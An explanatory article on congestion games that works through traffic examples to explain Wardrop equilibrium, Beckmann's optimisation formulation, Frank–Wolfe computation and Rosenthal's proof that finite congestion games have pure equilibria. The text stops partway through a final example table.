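# Congestion games: equilibrium when a strategy costs more the more people use it

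## What is a congestion game, and what does it mean for a strategy to become more expensive as more people use it?

A congestion game is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player picks one of several options that use shared resources, and a resource costs each user more as more players use it. Road traffic is the standard example. A route is quick when empty and slow when full, so the best route for one driver depends on where the others are driving. Electric car owners choosing a charging station face the same kind of problem, as do users choosing a delivery hub or a cloud server (*Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, 2026).

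The model began in traffic engineering. Engineers around 1950 usually forecast the use of a new road by assuming some speed on it and assigning every vehicle to its quickest route. In 1952 the British traffic researcher Wardrop pointed out in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* that speed depends on traffic, so moving vehicles onto a road changes the speeds used in the forecast. The traffic pattern and the travel times therefore have to be worked out together. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten formulated this problem mathematically in 1956, and in 1973 Robert Rosenthal defined the corresponding game for a finite number of players.

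### The bridge example

Suppose that 100 drivers travel each morning from the same suburb to the same city. They can cross a bridge, which takes 10 + n/2 minutes when n of them use it, or follow a long road, which always takes 40 minutes. If only 40 drivers cross, the bridge takes 30 minutes, and anyone on the long road can save almost ten minutes by switching to it. If 80 cross, the bridge takes 50 minutes and its users do better to leave. The pull in both directions stops when the two times are equal:

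10 + n/2 = 40, so n = 60.

Sixty drivers cross the bridge, forty take the long road, and all of them travel for 40 minutes.

The drivers are the players. The bridge and the long road are resources, meaning things that players share and that each have their own cost. A strategy is the set of resources a player chooses to use; here each strategy contains just one. The load on a resource is the number of players using it, and its cost function gives the cost to each user at each load. The cost function is 10 + n/2 for the bridge and a constant 40 for the long road. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) states the usual requirement that cost functions be continuous, never negative and never decreasing, so a constant is allowed.

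An equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower his own cost by switching strategy alone. Wardrop expected traffic to settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route", and traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium. Travel times need to be equal only across the routes people use. For example, with 50 drivers instead of 100, all of them would cross the bridge in 35 minutes, and nobody would switch to the long road because it takes 40.

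### The general model

Most strategies use more than one resource. Suppose both routes in the example end on the same city street, which takes 5 + m/20 minutes when m cars use it. All 100 commuters use the street, which adds 10 minutes and brings each trip to 50 minutes. The split between bridge and long road stays at 60 to 40 because the street adds the same time to both routes. If 40 townspeople then start using the street for their own trips, its load rises to 140 cars and its time to 12 minutes. Every commuter's trip then takes 52 minutes, even though the townspeople don't use the bridge.

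The general definition follows the same pattern. There is a finite collection of resources, and each resource e has a cost function cₑ. Each player has a list of available strategies, each of them a set of resources, and the lists may differ from player to player: the townspeople cannot choose the bridge. Once everyone has chosen, each resource e has a load xₑ, and a player who uses the strategy S pays

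cost of S = the sum of cₑ(xₑ) over all resources e in S.

Sandholm (2000), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, describes congestion games using commuters and streets but assumes no network structure, so the same definition covers computing jobs that each need several machines, or manufacturers that each need several inputs.

Under this definition, each additional player on a strategy adds to the load on all of its resources, which can raise the cost of that strategy and of every other strategy that shares a resource with it. Sandholm shows that these effects between strategies are symmetric. In the example, one more commuter adds a twentieth of a minute to each townsperson's trip, and one more townsperson adds the same amount to each commuter's.

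### A continuum of players or a finite number

The calculation that gave exactly 60 drivers compared the current travel times on the two routes and ignored the delay a driver adds by joining the bridge. This is valid in the continuum model, also called the nonatomic model, where players are so numerous and so small that no single one affects any load. Loads are then amounts of traffic and need not be whole numbers. A state is an equilibrium if every strategy in use costs no more, at the current loads, than any other strategy available to the same players.

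This comparison can fail when the cost functions are not continuous. Suppose that the authorities close a lane whenever more than 50 cars are on the bridge, which adds ten minutes to the crossing. The bridge takes 35 minutes at a load of 50 and more than 45 at any higher load, so no load brings it to 40 and no division of the drivers satisfies the condition. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) uses cost functions that jump in this way, and defines equilibrium by comparing a player's present cost with the cost on the other route just after a very small amount of traffic has moved there. Under that definition, a load of 50 is an equilibrium, because any driver who left the long road for the faster bridge would trigger the closure.

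In the finite, or atomic, model, each player adds noticeably to the load. A player considering a switch must count himself, so his cost on any resource he would newly join is the cost at a load of xₑ + 1. With 100 separate drivers, this changes the answer slightly.

| Drivers on the bridge | Minutes by bridge | Minutes by bridge if one more joins | Who gains by switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 39 | 39.5 | A driver on the long road, by half a minute |
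| 59 | 39.5 | 40 | Nobody |
| 60 | 40 | 40.5 | Nobody |
| 61 | 40.5 | 41 | A driver on the bridge, by half a minute |

Both 59 and 60 players on the bridge are equilibria. With 59, the bridge is half a minute faster than the long road, but nobody on the long road gains by switching, because one more player on the bridge removes the advantage. In equilibrium, the two travel times are therefore exactly equal in the continuum model, but in the finite model they can differ by up to the delay one player adds.

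That difference depends on the size of the players. If the 100 cars travel in ten convoys of ten, each acting as one player, the bridge carries either 50 or 60 cars in equilibrium, and crossing takes 35 or 40 minutes respectively. If the same traffic is divided among 1,000 players who each count for a tenth of a car, the equilibrium loads are 59.9 and 60. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) proved in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* that this narrowing is general. The equilibrium loads of finite games approach those of a continuum equilibrium if the number of players grows without limit, the size of the largest player shrinks to zero, and total traffic approaches a fixed level.

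Their theorem also covers equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of the bridge example, each of the 100 drivers crosses with probability 59/99. A driver who crosses then shares the bridge with 59 others on average and expects to take 40 minutes, the same as on the long road. The average load is about 59.6 cars, but on a given morning it is typically about five cars higher or lower, which changes the crossing time by about two and a half minutes. With 10,000 players who each count for a hundredth of a car, the typical deviation drops to about half a car. As players become smaller and more numerous, the chance variation in their independent choices largely cancels out, and in the limit the load is a fixed number.

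The gap between 50 and 60 depends on the size of the players, not their number, so adding more convoys of ten to the morning traffic would not change it. For this reason, *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) warns that convergence may need a very large number of players and that the continuum model should be used with care as a stand-in.

Real traffic also has some of the randomness that the continuum model removes. Cominetti and colleagues studied a second kind of limit, in which every driver counts as a full car but has only a small probability of being on the road at a given moment. The loads then remain random however many potential drivers there are. Their distribution approaches a Poisson distribution, which typically describes counts of many independent, individually unlikely events, and a continuum equilibrium with adjusted cost functions gives their averages.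 They compared this result with vehicle counts from one road in Dublin, taken in ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings over two years. The counts varied persistently from week to week, which fits a model that predicts a spread of loads better than one that predicts a single number. The continuum model is usually enough for questions about averages, and it makes the calculations much easier.

In both versions, minimising a single function of the loads gives an equilibrium, and much of the theory depends on this.

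### What rising costs do to a population

When a strategy's cost rises with use, each additional player makes it less attractive. Players switch to an option that is better than the rest until its advantage disappears. They therefore tend to spread over several strategies, even if they all have the same tastes and information. This happens without coordination, but the result can be wasteful because dividing the same players differently would lower their total cost.

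The same mechanism can cancel the benefit of improving a road. If engineers cut five minutes from the bridge, so that it takes 5 + n/2 minutes, ten more drivers switch to it. The bridge now carries 70 drivers, and everyone still travels for 40 minutes. The whole gain disappears because the long road takes 40 minutes however many drivers use it. If traffic slowed the long road too, the drivers who left it would shorten the trip for those who stayed, and everyone would keep part of the gain.

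The opposite happens when a strategy improves as more people use it. Replace the bridge with a ferry whose operator runs more boats when there are more passengers, so that the trip takes 70 − n/2 minutes. At 60 passengers, the ferry and the long road both take 40 minutes. One more passenger makes the ferry faster and gives everyone on the road a reason to switch, while one fewer gives the remaining passengers a reason to leave. The only stable outcomes are therefore that all 100 people take the ferry, at 20 minutes each, or that nobody does. A shared technical standard works the same way, because each new user makes it more useful to the others. Hockey helmets were partly like this too. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with a magazine report that players would not adopt helmets by individual choice. One reason was fear of ridicule from opponents,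 which presumably lessens as more players wear them. The formal definition of a congestion game allows both kinds of strategy, and Sandholm uses increasing cost functions for traffic and decreasing ones for cases where users benefit each other, but the analysis of congestion itself concerns the increasing kind.

### What the model assumes

A player's cost depends on his own strategy and on the loads, which count users regardless of who they are, so a lorry slows the bridge as much as a small car does. Cominetti and colleagues relax this by giving each player a weight and defining the load as the sum of the weights, so a lorry can count as three cars.

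Each resource's cost depends only on its own load. Traffic on the long road does not affect the cost of using the bridge, whereas at a real junction a queue on one road often blocks another. A strategy's cost is the sum of the costs of its resources. *Congestion Games* (Endriss, 2024) describes this as the absence of synergies between resources, so using two of them together brings neither a discount nor a penalty.

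The basic model assumes that everyone using a resource bears the same cost, so a 40-minute bridge crossing counts as 40 minutes both for a driver who hates bridges and for one who enjoys the view. This is a strong assumption for most applications outside traffic, and several papers have dropped it. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, lets each player's payoff from a strategy fall at a different rate as more people use it. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* keeps congestion on the resources but lets people value the outcomes differently. For example, one traveller may care more than another about reaching the same destination.

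Finally, the basic model fixes the amount of traffic in advance. All 100 drivers make the trip however long it takes, and none leaves an hour earlier or moves house. They base their decisions only on the stated cost. Wardrop conceded that road conditions and driving comfort also influence people's choice of route, but he left such factors out because he saw no easy way to allow for them.

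## What did Beckmann show about traffic equilibrium?

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, showed that an equilibrium of road traffic solves an optimisation problem. In a road network of any shape, the loads at which no driver gains by changing route are those that minimise a particular function of the traffic. This result gave researchers a way to prove that an equilibrium exists and, once they had computers and suitable algorithms, to calculate one for a whole city.

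### How the problem arose

Martin Beckmann, Bartlett McGuire and Christopher Winsten worked under the economist Tjalling Koopmans at the Cowles Commission for Research in Economics, then at the University of Chicago. During the Second World War Koopmans had studied how to organise merchant shipping at the lowest total cost. In such models, a route costs each ship the same however many ships use it. In 1951 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US military, began funding a broader study of resource allocation at Cowles. *Insights into the Why, How and When of the Traffic Network Equilibrium Model* (Boyce, 2005), which draws on the surviving papers, reports that RAND cared mostly about railways, perhaps because it wanted to estimate how much Soviet railways could carry. McGuire wrote in 1954 that the group had also hoped to learn about the layout of cities,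 in case the government decided to disperse them for defence.

The group started with a planner's problem in a discussion paper of August 1952, which was to find the traffic flows and speeds that would minimise the total cost of transport on a congested network. This is an optimisation problem, but drivers who choose for themselves have no common objective to optimise. Based on Beckmann's drafts from December 1953, Boyce thinks Beckmann understood the equilibrium but had not yet found a formulation for it. The group had a complete manuscript by May 1954, when RAND had already ended the project and most of the research staff were about to leave. RAND issued the work as a report in May 1955, and Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956.

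In Britain, Wardrop had meanwhile proposed two criteria for the distribution of traffic. The equal-times criterion is the equilibrium condition already described, in which every route in use has the same journey time. The minimum-average criterion makes the average journey time as short as possible. He thought traffic was more likely to meet the equal-times criterion in practice, but that the minimum-average criterion was more efficient because it uses the fewest vehicle-hours. He solved both for traffic choosing among separate parallel routes. For a network, where routes share roads, he called the problem "very complicated" and only suggested an approach.

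The idea that travel times equalize on two competing roads predates Beckmann. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, trace it to Kohl in 1841, Pigou in 1920 and Knight in 1924. But before Beckmann, nobody had a general mathematical description of equilibrium on a network.

### Drivers' choices, road capacity and demand

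In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, Beckmann and McGuire (1955) explain the economic reasoning without equations. They had drafted the paper by late 1953, before the group found its optimisation problem. They observe that traffic resembles a physical flow, but that this comparison leaves out the purposes of the people in the cars. A driver decides whether to travel, which route to take, how fast to go and how much risk to accept when overtaking. His trip takes money and time, and exposes him to danger and the nuisance of congestion. If his preferences among combinations of these are consistent, he behaves as though he put a money value on each, even if he could not name the figures. He then chooses the route that minimises his own cost.

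For practical forecasts they simplified this to travel time alone, which leads to the same prediction as Wardrop's equal-times criterion. They also assumed that each driver takes traffic conditions as given, which is the assumption behind the continuum model. They treated a large haulage company or an army, which can noticeably affect those conditions, as an exception.

Beckmann and McGuire described a road's capacity with the whole curve that relates speed to flow, whereas engineers usually gave a single number, such as the highest flow or the highest comfortable one. They kept the whole curve because where traffic settles on it depends on how many people want to use the road at that speed. Suppose that 600 vehicles an hour travel on a road at 30 miles per hour. If 700 drivers an hour find the road worth using at that speed, traffic grows and the speed falls. If only 500 do, traffic shrinks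 and the speed rises. The road is in equilibrium only if exactly 600 drivers an hour find it worth using at 30 miles per hour.

The curve depends on the drivers as well as the road. If everyone wants to drive at about 60 miles per hour, few need to overtake, and heavier traffic slows them only a little. If half want to drive at 30 and half at 60, the faster ones soon get stuck. A new fast road may attract the drivers who like speed, which would change the old road's curve too. The mathematical model treats each road's cost function as fixed.

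### The function that an equilibrium minimises

Take a group of travellers of total size d who all have the same strategies available. Let f(S) be the amount of traffic that uses strategy S, and let C(S) be the cost of S at the current loads, which is the sum of cₑ(xₑ) over its resources. Beckmann's function, B, adds up one integral for each resource:

B = the sum over all resources e of ∫ cₑ(z) dz, from z = 0 to z = xₑ.

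Each integral is the area under a road's cost function between zero and its current load. The problem is to choose nonnegative amounts f(S) that add up to d and make B as small as possible.

If a little more traffic uses S, the load on every resource in S rises by that amount. An integral grows at a rate equal to the height of the curve at its upper limit, so the integral for resource e grows at the rate cₑ(xₑ). Adding these rates over the resources in S gives the slope of B with respect to f(S). This slope is C(S), the cost to each user of S.

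The amounts must still add up to d. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to introduce a number u, called a multiplier, and to minimise

B + u × (d − the sum of all f(S)).

The slope of this expression with respect to f(S) is C(S) − u. If S carries some traffic at the minimum, its traffic could go up or down, so the slope must be zero. If S carries none, its traffic can only go up, so the slope must be zero or positive:

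- C(S) = u for every strategy with f(S) > 0
- C(S) ≥ u for every strategy with f(S) = 0

These are the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the mathematicians Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker had published in 1951 for optimisation under constraints of this kind. Because u is the same for all the group's strategies, every strategy in use costs u and every unused one costs at least u, which is the definition of an equilibrium. If there are several groups with different origins and destinations, each has its own d and u. Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, concludes that apparently no economist had used these conditions to set up a new problem before.

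In the bridge example, n drivers take the bridge and 100 − n take the long road. The integral for the bridge is 10n + n²/4, and the integral for the long road is 40 × (100 − n). Together they give

B = n²/4 − 30n + 4,000.

The slope of B is the bridge time, 10 + n/2, minus the 40 minutes on the long road, which comes to n/2 − 30. While the bridge is faster, the slope is negative, so moving drivers onto the bridge lowers B. The slope reaches zero at n = 60, where B is 3,100.

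With only 50 drivers, B becomes n²/4 − 30n + 2,000, and n cannot exceed 50. B is still falling when n reaches 50, so its minimum is at n = 50. The bridge then takes 35 minutes, so u = 35, and the unused long road would take 40 minutes.

### Beckmann's function is not total travel time

Drivers in equilibrium do not minimise their total travel time. At n = 60, each of the 100 drivers travels for 40 minutes, so the total is 4,000 minutes, not 3,100.

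| Drivers on the bridge | Minutes by bridge | Beckmann's function | Total travel time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 30 | 25 | 3,325 | 3,550 |
| 60 | 40 | 3,100 | 4,000 |
| 80 | 50 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 100 | 60 | 3,500 | 6,000 |

The difference comes from the bridge, since the long road contributes 1,600 minutes to both totals. The bridge's integral would be the total crossing time if drivers joined one after another and each was slowed only by the congestion already there. The first driver would then need about 10 minutes and the sixtieth about 40, for an average of 25 minutes and a total of 1,500. In fact all 60 drivers slow each other down, so each needs 40 minutes and the total is 2,400.

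Total travel time is smallest with 30 drivers on the bridge. This division satisfies Wardrop's minimum-average criterion, and Beckmann and colleagues analysed it alongside the equilibrium. They showed that total cost is lowest when all routes in use have the same marginal social cost, which is the traveller's own cost plus the extra cost he imposes on others. They also proposed efficiency tolls to bring drivers to that division.

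Sheffi's textbook chapter *Formulating the Assignment Problem as a Mathematical Program* (1985) describes Beckmann's function, B, as a purely mathematical construct with no intuitive economic or behavioural interpretation. Beckmann and colleagues introduced it without explaining what it measures, although they pointed out that equilibria in mechanics are also solutions of minimum or maximum problems. A ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl without trying to minimise anything, and drivers likewise respond only to their own travel times. When a small amount of traffic moves from one route to another, B changes by that amount multiplied by the difference in travel time between the two routes, so every switch to a faster route lowers B. Functions with this property are called potential functions, and a similar one exists for games with a finite number of players.

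### Why an equilibrium exists and how far equilibria can differ

If the cost functions are continuous, so is B. The possible divisions of a fixed amount of traffic form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function has a minimum on such a set. The Kuhn–Tucker conditions hold at that minimum, so an equilibrium exists.

A function is convex if its slope never falls as one moves in a fixed direction. The slope of each road's integral is the road's cost function, so if no road's cost ever falls as its load increases, every integral is convex, and so is their sum, B. A convex function can reach its minimum at more than one point, but every local minimum is a global minimum, so any point that satisfies the Kuhn–Tucker conditions minimises B. The equilibria are then exactly the divisions of traffic that minimise B.

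If every road's cost strictly increases with its load, only one set of loads minimises B. But some roads, like the long road, may have a constant cost. If there were two long roads, each always taking 40 minutes, the forty drivers who avoid the bridge could split between the two long roads in any way, so there would be many equilibria. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) note in *Wardrop Equilibria* that each road's cost is nevertheless the same in all of them.

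Because B is convex, the load on a road can differ between two equilibria only over a range in which the road's cost is constant. B has its minimum value at both equilibria, so by convexity it keeps that value as the loads move in a straight line from one to the other. B is the sum of the integrals of the roads' cost functions, and each integral is convex. If one integral curved upward along the way, another would have to curve downward to keep the sum level, which a convex function cannot do. Each integral must therefore be a straight line between the two equilibria, which requires the road's cost to be constant there.

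Even when the road loads are unique, the routes of particular groups may not be. Sheffi gives a network with two origins in which infinitely many combinations of route choices produce the same load on every road. In the bridge example, suppose 50 of the drivers come from the north of the suburb and 50 from the south. The 60 on the bridge could be 50 northerners and 10 southerners, or 30 of each. A model that reliably predicts how many drivers use the bridge may therefore not determine how many come from each group.

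When a cost falls with use, minimising Beckmann's function B can miss the better equilibrium. For the ferry from the previous section, which takes 70 − n/2 minutes with n passengers, B is 4,000 + 30n − n²/4. It rises until n = 60 and then falls, so its local minima are at the two ends, with 4,000 for an empty ferry and 4,500 for a full one. These are the two stable outcomes found earlier. The overall minimum is the empty ferry, although a full one would halve everyone's travel time.

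The derivation also assumes that each road's cost depends only on its own load. If traffic on one road affects the cost of another, the equilibrium may no longer be the solution to a minimisation problem.

### When fewer people travel as the trip gets longer

Beckmann and colleagues built their equilibrium model with variable demand from the start, though most textbooks begin with a fixed number of travellers, as we have assumed so far. In their model, the number of trips between two places falls as the cost of the trip rises, and the model determines that number together with the loads and travel times.

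To include this, read the demand function backwards. Let w(q) be the travel time at which exactly q people choose to make the trip. Since demand falls with travel time, w falls as q increases. The function to minimise is now

B − ∫ w(z) dz, from z = 0 to z = q,

and q is one of the unknowns. The conditions for the routes stay as before. There is one further condition: if anyone travels, the travel time u must equal w(q). The number of people on the road is then the number who want to travel at the time the trip actually takes. If w falls and the road costs never fall, the new function is convex as well, because subtracting the integral of a falling function adds upward curvature.

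Suppose that 180 − 2u people want to make the trip when it takes u minutes, so that the usual 100 drivers travel when it takes 40 minutes. A landslide then closes the long road. In the fixed-demand model, all 100 drivers take the bridge, and the trip takes 60 minutes. With variable demand, w(q) = 90 − q/2, and the function to minimise is q²/2 − 80q. It is smallest at q = 80, so the bridge takes 50 minutes and 20 of the usual drivers stay at home.

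If engineers cut five minutes from the crossing, the bridge takes 5 + q/2 minutes. The new equilibrium has 85 trips of 47.5 minutes, so the extra traffic uses up half of the improvement. A forecaster who assumes that the number of trips stays at 80 will predict 45 minutes, but 90 people would want to travel if the trip took 45 minutes. Beckmann and McGuire blamed the neglect of such generated traffic for the "embarrassingly frequent underestimation" of traffic on new roads.

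Variable demand also fits into the model with a fixed number of players. Sheffi explains how to add imaginary links to a network so that a method for fixed demand can solve the problem. In the example, suppose there are 180 potential travellers and staying at home is another strategy, which costs s/2 minutes when s people choose it. With the long road closed and the original bridge open, equilibrium requires 10 + (180 − s)/2 = s/2, which gives s = 100 and leaves 80 people on the bridge. The cost of staying at home rises with s because the people who care least about the trip give it up first.

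With only one road, minimising the new function means maximising the area between the demand curve and the road's cost curve. This area is larger than the travellers' net benefit, though an economist might mistake one for the other. With 80 trips of 50 minutes, the area is 3,200 minutes, but the travellers gain only 1,600 minutes over staying at home. The area is too large because it treats drivers as if they joined the road one at a time, each meeting only the congestion caused by those already on it. B understates total travel time for the same reason.

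### Reception

*Traffic Quarterly* rejected the Beckmann–McGuire paper in late 1953, but the book had three printings and a Spanish edition by 1959. Boyce lists nine reviews of the book and concludes that none of the reviewers recognised the significance of the equilibrium formulation. The *Wall Street Journal* called the book a "heavy" theoretical work. The reviewer for *Operations Research* came closer. He praised its picture of a highway system as a mechanism with complex feedback driven by many drivers' behaviour, but he did not connect the formulation with traffic forecasting either.

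Forecasters badly needed such a method at the time. Planners on large transport studies in Detroit and then Chicago were trying to calculate what the book had defined. Boyce and colleagues estimate that researchers in the United States and France took more than a decade to notice the book. They point out that basic research on transport had no dedicated journal and few conferences. The book also lacked an algorithm for solving the problem, which mattered to practitioners. The authors knew that one was needed but thought computers were too primitive for the attempt.

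Others rediscovered parts of the result in the meantime. Nagurney (2003), in *Influence of Beckmann, McGuire, and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, describes a 1963 master's thesis in which Jorgensen derived the optimisation problem for fixed demand without citing the book. The thesis influenced Stella Dafermos's doctoral work, which did cite the book. In 1969 Dafermos and Sparrow published algorithms for networks of any shape with nonlinear cost functions and proved that they converge. They also introduced the terms "user-optimised" and "system-optimised" for Wardrop's two criteria.

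### Computing an equilibrium

The most obvious way to calculate an equilibrium does not always work. Beckmann and McGuire suggested assigning all traffic to the quickest routes at the current speeds, calculating the new speeds, and repeating until nothing changes. They believed that this procedure would end because an equilibrium exists, provided that the change to the network was not too large. In the bridge example, making the bridge five minutes faster reduces its travel time to 35 minutes with its 60 users, so the procedure assigns all 100 drivers to it. The bridge then takes 55 minutes, so the next step moves everyone to the long road. The empty bridge now takes five minutes, so everyone moves back. These two steps repeat forever, although an equilibrium exists at n = 70.

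American planners used a similar procedure, and the Federal Highway Administration adopted a version that smoothed the travel times and averaged the last four assignments. Sheffi shows that the result can still be far from equilibrium.

Beckmann's function supplies what is missing, a rule for how much of the traffic to move at each step. In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a general method for minimising convex functions, and in the 1970s LeBlanc and others applied it to traffic. Starting with all 100 drivers on the original bridge, one iteration works as follows:

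1. Calculate the travel times at the current loads: 60 minutes by bridge and 40 by the long road.
2. Find the quickest route at these times and imagine all traffic on it. Here this means 100 drivers on the long road.
3. Move the loads part of the way towards that assignment, stopping where B is smallest. Moving 40% of the drivers leaves 60 on the bridge.

The quickest route gives the right direction because the slope of B with respect to each route's traffic is that route's travel time. If step 3 always moved all the traffic, the method would be the same as the one that goes back and forth forever. Sheffi points out that existing computer programs therefore needed only one additional step.

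One iteration reaches the equilibrium when there are two routes, but more routes require several. Sheffi works through a case with ten units of traffic and three roads, which take 10, 20 and 25 minutes when empty. In the table, A, B and C are the roads, and the share moved is the fraction of the traffic on the other two roads that switches to the quickest one.

| Iteration | Loads on A, B, C | Minutes on A, B, C | Quickest road | Share moved | Beckmann's function |
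|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 0, 0 | 947, 20, 25 | B | 59.6% | 1,975.00 |
| 2 | 4.04, 5.96, 0 | 35, 35, 25 | C | 16.1% | 197.00 |
| 3 | 3.39, 5.00, 1.61 | 22.3, 27.3, 35.3 | A | 3.5% | 189.98 |
| 4 | 3.62, 4.83, 1.55 | 26.1, 26.3, 25.3 | C | 2.0% | 189.44 |
| 5 | 3.54, 4.73, 1.72 | 24.8, 25.8, 25.4 | A | 0.7% | 189.33 |
| Result | 3.59, 4.70, 1.71 | 25.6, 25.7, 25.4 | | | 189.33 |

After three iterations, the travel times are within about a minute of each other. The Federal Highway Administration's version uses the same number of quickest-route searches and ends with travel times of 13.7, 27.3 and 26.8 minutes.

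Sheffi wrote in the 1980s that four to six iterations were usually enough for a large city, given the quality of the data. High precision takes much longer because the method tends to zigzag near the equilibrium. Correa and Stier-Moses reported in 2010 that most commercial programs still used it, although faster algorithms existed. One of these, by Hillel Bar-Gera, handles the traffic from one origin at a time. In the 1970s, Evans had developed an efficient method for variable demand.

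The form of the problem matters so much because real networks are so large. *Network Models of Route Choice*, published by the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, cites practical cases with a million origin–destination pairs and a billion routes in use. No program could conveniently list and compare all those routes. The Frank–Wolfe method needs only the load on each road and, in each iteration, one quickest route for each pair.

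## Why does a finite group of players always have a pure equilibrium?

Many games with a finite number of players have no pure equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium in which no player randomises. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a coin from the second if the sides match and loses one if they differ. If both show heads, the second player does better by switching to tails. The first then does better by switching to tails too, after which the second wants to switch back to heads, and then so does the first. In each of the four possible states, one player wants to switch.

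A finite game with no pure equilibrium still has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, as John Nash proved in 1951. In matching pennies, for example, both players toss their coins. It is less plausible that commuters choose their routes at random each morning, but congestion games always have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, proved that there is always at least one pure equilibrium when a finite number of players choose routes through a network. Another of his papers from the same year covers resources in general, such as inputs that several firms share.

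Beckmann's argument applies to traffic that divides into arbitrarily small amounts, so it does not prove that a finite group of players has a pure equilibrium. Rounding its solution to whole drivers can also give loads far from equilibrium. In one of Rosenthal's examples, six people travel from the same place to six different destinations. Each can take a direct road of his own, which costs 40x² at load x, or a route through a junction. The shared road to the junction costs 7 + x, and the roads beyond it are free. If traffic is divisible, half of each person's traffic goes each way at equilibrium, so the junction road carries 3 units and both routes cost 10. But the direct road costs a whole traveller 40, while the junction route costs at most 13, so the only equilibrium sends all six through the junction, twice the load in the divisible case.

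### Rosenthal's proof

Rosenthal replaced the integral in Beckmann's function with a sum. For each resource, add up its cost at a load of 1, at a load of 2 and so on up to its current load. Then add the results for all resources:

R = the sum over all resources e of cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ).

A resource that nobody uses contributes nothing. Now suppose that one player switches from strategy S to strategy T while everyone else stays put.

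- If a resource belongs to both S and T, or to neither, its load stays the same. Its part of R does not change, and neither does what the player pays for it.
- If a resource belongs to T but not to S, its load rises from xₑ to xₑ + 1. R gains the term cₑ(xₑ + 1), which is what the player now pays there.
- If a resource belongs to S but not to T, its load falls from xₑ to xₑ − 1. R loses the term cₑ(xₑ), which is what the player used to pay there.

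R therefore changes by the sum of the new costs minus the sum of the old ones, which is exactly the change in the player's own cost.

A finite number of players with a finite number of strategies can produce only a finite number of states, so R reaches its minimum in at least one of them. If a player could lower his own cost in that state by switching strategies, the switch would lower R by the same amount, which is impossible because R is already at its minimum. The state is therefore a pure equilibrium.

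Much like Beckmann's function, R is the total cost the players would incur if they arrived one after another and each incurred only the cost at the moment he arrived. Since a load counts users regardless of who they are, the order of arrival does not affect this total, and any player can be treated as the last to arrive. The last player arrives at the full load, so he incurs his actual cost in the game. R is therefore any one player's cost plus an amount that depends only on what the others do, which is why it can follow the costs of all the players at once.

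### The bridge again

With n of the 100 drivers on the bridge, the bridge contributes 10n + n(n + 1)/4 to R and the long road contributes 40 × (100 − n). Together they give

R = n(n + 1)/4 − 30n + 4,000.

Suppose 50 drivers are on the bridge and one more joins them from the long road. His travel time falls by 4.5 minutes, from 40 to 35.5, and R falls by the same amount, from 3,137.5 to 3,133. But total travel time rises by 20.5 minutes, because he delays the 50 drivers already on the bridge.

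R has its lowest value, 3,115, at both n = 59 and n = 60, the two equilibrium loads found earlier for the finite model. R exceeds Beckmann's function by n/4 because the sum counts all the congestion each driver adds at once, while the integral adds it gradually.

### Costs need not rise

Rosenthal points out that the proof doesn't require costs to be nonnegative or to never fall. It doesn't require continuity either, since each cost function is just a list of numbers. An equilibrium therefore exists here even with the lane closure above 50 cars, which ruled one out under the basic definition in the continuum model. With 50 drivers on the bridge, none of them gains by leaving. A fifty-first would trigger the closure and need 45.5 minutes, so nobody leaves the long road either.

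The ferry that improves with use also has two pure equilibria, its stable outcomes of full and empty. The unstable equilibrium at 60 passengers exists only in the continuum model, because in the finite model a sixty-first passenger improves the service by joining and travels in 39.5 minutes instead of 40. Sandholm notes that in any finite game with a function like R, every pure equilibrium is a local minimum of that function, whereas an equilibrium of the continuum model can be a maximum.

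Each person's cost also falls with use when people split a bill. Apt's *Potential Games* describes two people who can share one of two roads, with total costs of 2 and 3. If both use the more expensive road, each pays 1.5, and neither gains by switching because using the cheaper road alone would cost 2. Sharing the cheaper road is also an equilibrium.

The proof requires each player to add exactly one unit to the load of every resource he uses. Suppose one person controls two of the 60 cars on the bridge and wants to minimise the sum of their travel times. If he moves both to the long road, he avoids two 40-minute crossings, or 80 minutes in all, but the terms that R loses, for the fifty-ninth and sixtieth cars, add up to only 79.5. Rosenthal gives an example with no pure equilibrium, in which a dispatcher controls two vehicles. Similarly, for the continuum model, Dupont, Petit and Séguret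 (2026) find in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* that a potential function generally does not exist when players contribute unequally to congestion.

### An equilibrium that does not minimise R

The proof shows that a state with the smallest R is an equilibrium, but other states can be equilibria too. Rosenthal gives an example with two players and six roads. Player 1 travels from A to B and can take roads 1 and 3 or roads 2 and 4. Player 2 travels from A to C and can take roads 1 and 5 or roads 2 and 6. Roads 1 and 2 cost x² at load x, road 6 costs 1, and the other three are free.

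| Player 1's roads | Player 2's roads | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 and 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

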